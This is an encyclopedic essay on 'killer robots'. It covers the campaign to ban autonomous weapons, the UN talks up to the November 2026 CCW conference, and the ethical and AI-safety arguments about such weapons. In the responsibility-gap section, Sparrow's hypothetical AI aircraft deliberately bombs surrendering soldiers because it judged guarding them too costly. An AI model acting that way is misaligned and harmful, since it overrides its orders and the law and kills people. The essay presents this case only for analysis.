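# "Killer robots": the name for autonomous weapons and its place between AI ethics and AI safety

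## The phrase, the campaign and the United Nations talks

"Killer robots" is the popular name for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. People still design them, load them and send them out, but no person picks the particular target or approves the particular strike. Human Rights Watch (2026), the rights organisation that did most to spread the name, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, both define the weapons in almost these words. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* adds that, as a result, whoever uses such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will hit. Diplomats prefer the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

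The AI ethics camp prioritizes present harms, rights, law and accountability, while the AI safety camp prioritizes the danger that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

### From two academics to a campaign

The present debate dates from 2007. That August, Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, warned in a Guardian article headlined "Robot wars are a reality" that armies planned to give machines the power to kill. The philosopher Robert Sparrow supplied the phrase the same year with a paper in the Journal of Applied Philosophy. "Killer Robots" argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. Two years later Sharkey, Sparrow and two colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small group of academics.

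The phrase reached a wide public on 19 November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published "Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots". According to the report, fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. Its argument was mainly legal. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. The report argued that a machine could do neither reliably, that it would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing, and that victims would have nobody to hold accountable. Human Rights Watch therefore asked states to ban the development, production and use of these weapons before any army had them.

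Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive that instead permitted autonomous weapons, subject to review by senior officials. It required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### Why campaigners chose the name

Five years passed between Sparrow's paper and the first big report. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies why advocacy groups adopt some causes and ignore others, examined this gap in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She interviewed leading campaigners at length and observed their main events. She found that disarmament groups avoided the subject from 2007 to 2010 because it sounded like science fiction. Their concern was reasonable, because a group that lobbies defence ministries depends on its credibility, and a delegate who brings up robots after a session on landmines may not get a second meeting.

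Human Rights Watch, by contrast, then chose to use the phrase. Its staff knew what it would call to mind and hoped it would attract press attention. Mary Wareham, who worked there and became the coalition's first coordinator, admitted that they meant the title to provoke. By one measure the choice quickly succeeded, as "Losing Humanity" became the organisation's most downloaded report.

The press took up the theme, as the headlines in Carpenter's bibliography show. The Economist ran "Terminator or Robocop?" in May 2013, and a year later the Wall Street Journal ran "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations". Some of the coverage was unfriendly, such as a February 2013 Forbes piece on "Fear and the Killer Robot Meme". By 2014 the campaigners had stopped distancing themselves from the films and begun to use them. Wareham wrote a post that February titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages",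 and another in May, days before diplomats first met on the subject, on how science fiction might become reality.

Some members of the coalition were uneasy with this. Members disputed the logo, and the mascot they took onto the streets was a friendly robot. The mascot fitted a point that campaigners have had to make ever since, that they object only to machines that choose whom to attack, not to robots in general or even to most military robots.

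Interviews of this kind are good evidence of why people chose a name but weaker evidence of its effect. The campaigners were looking back on a risky choice that had worked. The downloads include people who were only curious as well as those who were convinced, and the report also had the backing of a famous organisation, which Sharkey and Sparrow had lacked. Human Rights Watch could quite possibly have brought the subject to the United Nations with a duller title, though a little later and with less media coverage.

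### The coalition and what it asks for

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that launched in London on 23 April 2013. Several of its founders had already campaigned against other weapons. Jody Williams, who took part in the launch, had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines. Others had campaigned against cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area.

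The campaign against killer robots took its plan from the earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Campaigners first sought a landmine ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, but in 1996 the members agreed only to restrictions. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and they had a treaty banning anti-personnel mines by the end of 1997. Norway took the same approach to cluster munitions, and that ban opened for signature in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, but campaigners argue that a ban makes a weapon disreputable even for states that stay outside it.

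Landmines had maimed people for decades, and anyone could photograph the victims, but in 2013 the opponents of autonomous weapons had no victims to show. This partly explains why they relied so heavily on the name "killer robots". Their best precedent was the less famous ban on blinding laser weapons, which the CCW's members adopted in 1995, before any army had used such weapons in battle.

The coalition therefore began by demanding a pre-emptive ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It has since changed its position. The word "pre-emptive" became outdated first, because armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). A total ban also risked covering defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, which many states sympathetic to the campaign own.

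Stop Killer Robots now wants a treaty with two tiers. The first would prohibit some systems, chiefly those that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target human beings. The second would regulate the rest, for instance by limiting the kinds of target, the area and the length of time for which a weapon may operate. The underlying principle is meaningful human control, which means that a person must keep real, informed control over each use of force. The ICRC likewise aims to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons. This narrower demand is easier for a government to accept than a total ban, but harder to put in a slogan. The coalition has kept its name, so people who hear it for the first time will still suppose that it wants to ban all autonomous weapons.

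### Ten years and more in Geneva

The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. Its main text contains little about particular weapons, and separate protocols restrict or ban specific kinds, including incendiary weapons, mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so a proposal passes unless a member formally objects. The forum is attractive because the big military powers belong to it, but each of them can veto any proposal.

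In November 2013, seven months after the London launch, the members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, which took place the following May. Two more informal meetings followed. In December 2016 a review conference, a larger gathering that the members hold about every five years, set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the members endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. These include the principles that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use.

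After that, the process slowed almost to a halt. In December 2021, the Sixth Review Conference agreed only to ten days of meetings the next year. The Stop Killer Robots coalition, in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*, said this fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

States that wanted a treaty therefore also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority but is not binding. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked leaders to launch negotiations on a binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", as quoted in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A few weeks later, Austria and 43 co-sponsors put a resolution to the Assembly's disarmament committee, where 164 states voted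 for it by the ICRC's count. The full Assembly adopted it that December by 152 votes to 4.

A second resolution, in 2024, led to two days of consultations in New York the next spring. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour of a third in late 2025. The resolutions won large majorities, but they were modest. The 2023 text stressed an urgent need to address the challenges the weapons raise, which a government could vote for without wanting a treaty.

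From 2023, the expert group in Geneva had the new task of drawing up "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. The task left open what sort of instrument it would be. The members' annual meeting in 2025 does not suggest much urgency. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows these talks, and delegations skipped the general debate. They scheduled expert meetings for March 2026 and for 31 August to 4 September, and the Seventh Review Conference for 16 to 20 November.

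### The November 2026 conference

The coalition wanted that conference to produce a mandate to negotiate a legal instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching such negotiations, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press dispatch published by ABC News. The ICRC asked for binding rules within a year, and both Guterres and Pope Leo XIV supported the call. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published four days before the conference opened, warned that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

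Russia held up the proceedings on the first morning by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, adds that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and shut out observers, including the European Union. Delegates got around this by talking informally. In the last hours, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions because they feared leaving without an agreement. Negotiators announced a deal at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

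The deal commits the members to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, within the bounds of international humanitarian law, and gives the expert group until 2028 to present its results. Diplomats left out any mention of a binding treaty, as Stanciuc notes, but did not rule one out. The members have put off until 2028 the question that divides them most, whether the rules will be legally binding, along with any agreement on what the rules will forbid.

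Participants disagreed about the outcome. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it a significant achievement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the same words but allowed that the glass might be half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate had been watered down. The deal is an advance on the 2021 outcome, since it provides two years of work on an actual text instead of ten days of meetings. But it clearly falls short of the 2023 appeal by Guterres and Spoljaric, who wanted negotiations finished by the end of 2026. ABC News describes that date as a deadline for starting negotiations, which the conference also missed.

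Accounts differ slightly on which states resisted binding rules. According to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story, the opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers. Stanciuc relays a longer list that two EU diplomats gave Politico, which adds Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey. That list rests on anonymous sources from one side of the negotiation. The Europeans were also divided. France wanted a "hybrid document", binding in some parts and not in others, while Germany spoke of an "international instrument" and avoided the word "protocol", which in this convention means a legally binding agreement.

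The counts of supporters are hard to compare because they measure different things. In early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had backed moving to negotiations, of which 70 belonged to the CCW and so had a say in its decisions. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the November conference, counts support for a binding instrument. A state can favour one in principle without pressing for talks to begin, so the difference does not necessarily mean that 22 states changed their position in eleven weeks. The Express Tribune's "around 100" refers to countries that wanted binding rules within a short time, and is probably a rounding of much the same group. The General Assembly's 156 and 164 are votes for resolutions and should not be compared with these counts. On the narrower counts, the states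 that want a treaty or something close to one equal a clear majority of the CCW's membership in number, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to adopt one.

This has revived talk of negotiating outside the convention. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider it. Campaigners had already proposed this. When an earlier round in Geneva ended without agreement, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International UK said that committed states should take the lead elsewhere, as others had done on landmines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots has since urged governments to start negotiating "with all those who are willing to do so". Such talks would not need the consent of states that opposed them, and Russia could not hold up their agenda. But the resulting treaty would at first bind only the states that already wanted the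 rules.

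## The ethical case: dignity, responsibility and human control

Governments that see no need for a treaty can point to the existing law of war. Alistair Burt, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in March 2013 that international humanitarian law was "sufficient to regulate the use of these weapons". The British organisation Article 36, one of the campaign's founders, disputed this a month later in *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). That April Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, completed a longer case for the UN Human Rights Council, *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He asked whether machines could obey the law of war, and then whether anyone should let them decide to kill even if they could.

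Heyns urged every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, assembling, acquiring, transferring, deploying and using autonomous weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. This was less than the ban that Human Rights Watch had demanded five months earlier. His proposal left out research, and he acknowledged that the value of free scientific inquiry discourages people from regulating it. He thought 2013 was the right time to act because people understand a weapon's risks poorly before it exists, but once it exists, powerful interests want to keep it. He pointed out that armies first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and armed them later. He praised the Pentagon's 2012 directive as "a form of moratorium", although it allowed the weapons after review.

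### Could a machine fight more lawfully than a soldier?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known argument for autonomous weapons. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge as well as by mistake, and a robot feels none of these emotions. Arkin proposed fitting military robots with an "ethical governor", a component meant to keep them within the law of war. Heyns accepted much of the reasoning and added that robots do not rape. He gave the example of a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter. The soldier may shoot at once to save his own life, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first.

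The standard for autonomous weapons is how people actually behave in war, and Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, called human compliance with the law "appallingly low". If a machine complied better, commanders might even have a duty to use it, as some human rights groups have argued about precision bombs.

The law requires judgement as well as accuracy. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2018) uses an example from Noel Sharkey. Software could conceivably choose the munition that would kill the fewest children near a school, but someone must also decide whether the military gain justifies any attack there. She sees no good reason to expect that engineers can program or train a machine to make such a moral decision. However, AI has become far better at interpreting context since 2018, so her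 view is a weak basis for a permanent ban.

Heyns's answer was less absolute. He thought a weapon might comply if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, but not if it had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter. In 2017 he added that if a commander sends a weapon to a place without civilians, it will not hit any, but the commander has made the distinction, not the weapon.

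Arkin's comparison with the frightened soldier also leaves out the drone pilot. An operator in another country doesn't need to shoot first in self-defence, so remote control already removes much of the fear, though not the anger or the mistakes. Amanda Sharkey notes that better sensors can inform a person as well as a machine. Autonomy adds speed and the ability to keep fighting after an enemy has cut the communication link. These are military advantages, but they help civilians less than Arkin's argument suggests. Heyns also worried that governments might go to war more readily if they could send machines. Total deaths could then rise even if each war killed fewer people.

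### Lawful killing and dignity

Even if Arkin is right that the machines would save lives, Heyns asked in 2013 whether it might be "inherently wrong" to let them decide whom to kill. If it was, he held, no level of technical competence could justify using them. The objection applies even to killing enemy soldiers, which the law allows an army to do. In his 2017 article, he based it on the right to dignity, which the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights states more plainly than most human rights treaties.

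Heyns argues that a soldier who may lawfully be a target keeps his other rights, including dignity. Dignity requires others to treat him as a separate and irreplaceable person. An autonomous weapon cannot do this, because it has no understanding of what a life is worth. The people who programmed or launched it cannot do it either, because they decided in advance, without knowing the circumstances in which the soldier would die. So nobody has considered whether this particular death is necessary, and the soldier has become merely an object to destroy. Heyns compared this to a mandatory death penalty, in which legislators require judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. Many lawyers think that such a law violates the right to life, even where the death penalty itself is legal, because a judge has to be free to consider the individual case.

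Heyns also wanted to preserve the chance of mercy. A soldier can decline to fire even when the law permits it, whereas a machine set to use all the force the law allows would fire. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied bomber and escorted it to safety, although shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross.

Critics reply that a bomb or an artillery shell understands nothing either. Saxton, writing in Lawfare in 2016, asked whether infantrymen mowed down by machine guns in the First World War died with any more dignity than the victims of an autonomous weapon would. Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, writes that there is no tradition of granting enemies "the right to die a dignified death in war" (quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*). *Lethal autonomous weapon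 systems and respect for human dignity* (Kahn, 2022) argues that those who want a ban on grounds of dignity need to name a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that always conflicts with human dignity, but they have not agreed on one.

Heyns's account offers an answer to the point about shells. A gunner or an officer chose to fire the shell at something, so the proper comparison is between the decisions behind the shell and the autonomous weapon. This works well for a sniper's bullet, but less well for a barrage on a map square or a missile fired at distant coordinates, where nobody thinks about the individuals who will die. Either the dignity argument also rules out a good deal of ordinary warfare, or it requires something looser than attention to each person.

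Heyns chose the looser version. He required human deliberation "somewhere in the decision-making loop" behind an attack, but not before every release of force. A commander who sends a weapon against tanks in a small area for an hour could meet that requirement, but one who sends it to find enemies across a province for a month probably could not. This version of the argument is persuasive, but it rules out only autonomous weapons that people launch without deciding on anything definite.

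Amanda Sharkey, who supports a ban, sees similar limits in the dignity argument. She agrees that autonomous weapons offend against dignity, but says that other weapons that cause extreme suffering do too, and that people disagree about what the word means. For example, a South Korean university president promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", but it was unclear whether this excluded all military work or only a few weapons. She would use dignity alongside other arguments and put more weight on what machines cannot do.

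### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument also starts from respect for the enemy, but it does not depend on any account of dignity. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its orders were clear. The AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime.

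Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army that kills without anyone taking responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, he writes, and the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to try.

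The programmers are the obvious people to blame, and they are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its makers did not predict or control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out. Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells land off target, and Sparrow agrees that this is right for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be punished for a decision that someone or something else made, which becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous.

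The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to pity or remorse. If engineers ever built such a machine, it would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death. The army would then lose its main reason for using robots, which is to avoid risking its own people.

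Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, but who are too young to be fully responsible for them. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, military robots will also be too autonomous for their commanders to control fully, but not autonomous enough to be fully responsible for what they do. He concludes that using them would be unethical.

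Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. In his view, either the weapon is a genuine agent, which bears responsibility and has rights or interests of its own, or it makes no genuine decisions and is really a human institution in physical form. In the second case, the people who wrote its rules, approved it and deployed it are acting through it, and assigning blame is the familiar problem of dividing responsibility among many people.

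Child soldiers are a problem for Robillard, because a ten-year-old with a rifle does seem to make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. But a child has desires, and it is much less clear that a targeting system does. Robillard's description of autonomous weapons as an institution in physical form seems right for the weapons that armies have today. Sparrow takes a similar view of the autonomous weapons of 2007, which he treats as no different in principle from other long-range weapons that may go astray.

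In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accept the middle ground but deny that it leaves nobody to blame. They propose that a president or general should agree in advance to take the blame, or the praise, for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. It would be unfair to pick an officer to blame after the event, but not to punish one who had freely agreed. A ship's captain already answers for acts of the crew that he did not cause. If nobody is willing to accept this responsibility, the army should not deploy the weapon. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept it. They do not endorse the weapons.

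This proposal does more to avoid unfairness to the officer than to give the victims what they are owed. The families would learn who was responsible, but the person who signed might have no idea why the machine attacked. Criminal courts would also hesitate, because they usually require proof of what the accused knew or intended, which a signature doesn't provide. The proposal would probably work best as a deterrent, since a general who might go to prison has a strong reason to test the weapon first.

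Even if Robillard were right about the philosophy, a legal gap in responsibility would remain. Heyns explained that a commander is guilty of a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known of it and failed to act, and he may not understand the software well enough for this to apply. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but usually in a foreign country and at a cost that few could afford. Heyns's suggested remedies included assigning responsibility before deployment, and recording every lethal operation and reviewing the footage afterwards, both of which a government could adopt without settling the philosophical question.

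### Meaningful human control

The objections about dignity and responsibility are both much weaker when a person really decides on an attack, which explains the appeal of "meaningful human control". Article 36 coined the term, according to *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Heyns had adopted it by 2017 as the line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

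Article 36 was responding to two British government statements that seemed to conflict. In March 2013, a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 paper, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire without approval. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the legal requirements. Both statements could be true if setting the limits of a weapon's mission counts as human control, since somebody always sets them. In Article 36's view, that was plainly not enough, so "meaningful" control had to require more.

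The organisation set minimum conditions for each individual attack. The people who plan and carry out the attack must know about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object as a target, the purpose of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects in that area. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to further attacks that need fresh thought.

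A human who approves every target may still not meet these conditions for control. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. An operator with a few seconds for each target is in much the same position if all he sees is the computer's label. He cannot check the label, so if it is wrong and he takes the blame, he takes it for the computer's error. Sparrow foresaw this problem in 2007, using the case of a fighter pilot who relies on software to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. Supervisors with a veto have the same problem. Heyns pointed out that a machine may decide in nanoseconds, on data that its supervisor cannot examine, which leaves the human out of the loop in practice.

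Conversely, a weapon can pass the test even if nobody approves each shot. A ship's automatic guns shoot down incoming missiles without such approval, but the crew can understand what sets off the sensors and can limit where and for how long the guns are active. Defenders of such systems argue that this is enough control. The test therefore does not follow the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, since it can reject a system in which a person approves every strike and accept one in which nobody does.

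Several governments prefer other terms to "meaningful human control". The American directive calls only for "appropriate levels" of human judgement. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control* records that Article 36 has itself listed "appropriate" human judgement among terms for "the same or similar concepts". "Meaningful" is hardly more precise than "appropriate", but Article 36 applies its term to individual attacks, and the directive does not. A commander can exercise judgement once, when deciding to send the weapon, and then have no control over what it does. Britain later adopted "context appropriate human involvement", which UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, complained "could mean almost anything".

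By May 2025, the draft from the CCW's expert group in Geneva used both nouns, in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States can agree to this compromise more easily than they can apply it. It would constrain armies more if it also specified what an operator must know and how large an area and how long a period one decision can cover.

### The public conscience

Campaigners also appeal to public opinion, and the Martens Clause gives them a legal reason to do so. This long-standing provision of the law of war protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty rule applies. Heyns granted that critics might object to an emotive term like "killer robots", but thought the strength of people's intuitive reaction was itself a reason for lawyers to take notice. He also cited psychological research suggesting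 that an atrocity by algorithm would cause a greater outcry than the same atrocity by human beings.

Charli Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the campaign, polled 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found that 55 per cent opposed fully autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, objected that such polls present the weapons without context. He ran two survey experiments on Americans, described in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Respondents were more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more supportive of using them when this would protect American troops.

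These results weaken the claim that the weapons already offend the public conscience, at least in the United States, because a settled moral objection should not change so easily. They do not refute it, because people may think something is wrong and still accept it to save their own soldiers, and the law of war exists partly to restrain them when they are tempted. Support or opposition alone also cannot show whether people fear accidents, which better engineering might reduce, or share Heyns's belief that a machine should not make the decision at all.

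## The AI safety case, and whether it is a distraction

In July 2015 thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Their main reason was the risk of an arms race, not dignity or responsibility. They feared the race would end with cheap weapons in the hands of anyone who wanted to kill a lot of people. The letter was hosted by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, above all from advanced AI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped to launch the letter, recalls that 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it (*Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Issues in Science and Technology). Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both Skype and FLI, among the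 signatories.

### The 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) grants that robots might spare soldiers' lives and might also make wars easier to start, but it treats whether to begin a global AI arms race as the more important question. It argues that if one major power pushed ahead, the others would almost certainly follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The letter says they would eventually reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords. It also warns that a public backlash against AI weapons could hurt the field of AI and deprive society of its other benefits.

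The signers asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This covered armed drones that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria, but not cruise missiles, or remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. The word "offensive" presumably spared defensive systems, but the signers did not define it, and many weapons can serve either purpose.

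The letter warned only of what people would do with weapons that work. Some of the coverage gave a different impression. Defense One's *The Scientists and Technologists Who Want To Keep AI Out of Weapons* (2015) opened by suggesting that we take the warnings of RoboCop more seriously, although its subheading correctly described a plea against an arms race. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* called the letter a demand for a ban on "evil robots", but corrected this in the next sentence. Later headlines went further, such as one from the Sun, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), about a university's "killer AI robot army that could destroy humanity". Russell complains that such coverage makes people think the danger is Skynet, the computer network in the Terminator films that becomes conscious and turns on humanity. He says this has never been a real problem.

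Russell also disagreed with Human Rights Watch, which had asked for his support in February 2013 and warned him that a robot might shoot children playing with toy guns. He came to think this emphasis on accidents was a strategic mistake. Engineers may well reduce the accidents, but a more accurate weapon is also more useful to somebody who wants to kill every man in a city. He also doubted that moral appeals would move the governments that mattered, so he appealed to their self-interest when he addressed the CCW in 2015. By his account, this made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British.

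### The founders' letter and the pledge

In August 2017, 116 people, many of them founders of AI and robotics companies, asked the CCW's member governments to find ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse and avoid destabilising effects. Their letter, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), does not contain the word "ban". The accompanying press release did say that the group wanted a ban, as Fortune (2017) pointed out, and many readers remembered only the call for a ban.

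Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised that they themselves would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. They gave a moral reason, that machines should not take lives when nobody would be culpable, and a pragmatic one, that the weapons would destabilise every country. At the launch, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals as signers. Nobody enforces the pledge, and a company that makes no weapons gives up little by signing it. The institute's best-known later appeals, the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, are about advanced AI in general, so neither is really a successor to the pledge.

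### "Slaughterbots"

Russell wanted images that could compete with the Terminator. With money from FLI, he helped make "Slaughterbots", a short film that he presented in Geneva in November 2017 at a Campaign to Stop Killer Robots event (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). In the film, an arms company's chief executive shows off a tiny drone that recognises and kills chosen people. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and students. Russell appears at the end to say that the film is "more than just speculation" (quoted in Romano, *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet*). Millions of people watched it. Some of Russell's AI colleagues thought the chief executive's sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

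Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive, replied the next month in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought the film was excellent propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban. He accepted that engineers could build the drones but disputed four assumptions about people and governments: that states would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that states could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks. He also thought it was already too late to keep the underlying technology from terrorists, who could turn hobby drones into crude weapons. If so, a treaty would not stop small attacks, and its value would depend on preventing large ones.

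Russell, Max Tegmark (an MIT physicist and president of FLI) and two colleagues wrote a point-by-point reply. According to Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they argued that states may have good reason to build large drone forces, that defence is difficult, and that terrorists could obtain enough drones for a coordinated attack. Scharre answered that he expected more drone attacks by armed groups, but not on the scale of mass destruction. He wrote for CNAS (2018) that the disagreement had as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering.

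That seems right, and it makes the film hard to judge. It shows several institutions having failed at once, which nobody can test in a laboratory. FLI released a sequel in December 2021. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, describes it as showing the weapons after they have spread to any group that wants to attack a particular population.

### Aguirre's three claims

The film did not persuade everyone who worries about catastrophic risk. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, had the impression that many effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, thought autonomous weapons were unimportant. He answered them in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020).

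Aguirre argues first that governing these weapons is practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. In both cases rivals are tempted to race, governments keep secrets, and people may be unable to predict or control what they have built. The danger in both comes from incompetence in early versions and from competence in later ones. AI researchers overwhelmingly oppose an arms race in these weapons and few companies profit from them, so Aguirre thought this was the easiest chance for military powers to learn to cooperate on AI. Six years later, the CCW's members have agreed to two more years of work on a text that may not bind anyone. If this was the easiest chance, the prospects for cooperating on AGI look worse, although diplomats can also learn from a failed attempt.

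His second claim is that some of the weapons belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological arms. Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill a great many people without an army. Tanks don't qualify, because deaths from tanks rise roughly with the number of soldiers involved, but a swarm of small autonomous drones could. Such drones would also be more selective than a nuclear bomb and leave buildings standing, so an aggressor might be more willing to use them. Russell adds that the killing could grow from ten victims to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold at which the world would react.

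Aguirre's third claim is that autonomous weapons make war more likely, because they put fewer of the attacker's soldiers at risk and victims may not know who sent them. He worries most about these weapons fighting each other. A commander wants to predict what a weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict its behavior can defeat it, so designers have a reason to make weapons less predictable as well as faster. Two such forces facing each other across a border might start fighting and escalate before any officer could intervene.

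Aguirre estimates the expected number of extra deaths as *r* × *p* × *D*, where *p* is the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, *D* is the number of people it would kill, and *r* is the proportion by which autonomous weapons raise the chance. He takes *p* from estimates that run from 0.5 to 20 per cent, puts *D* at 1 to 7 billion, and sets *r* at 10 per cent. Because *r* is a relative increase, a 20 per cent chance of war would become 22 per cent.

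- Low end: 0.1 × 0.005 × 1 billion = 500,000 deaths.
- High end: 0.1 × 0.2 × 7 billion = 140 million deaths. (Aguirre rounds this to 150 million.)

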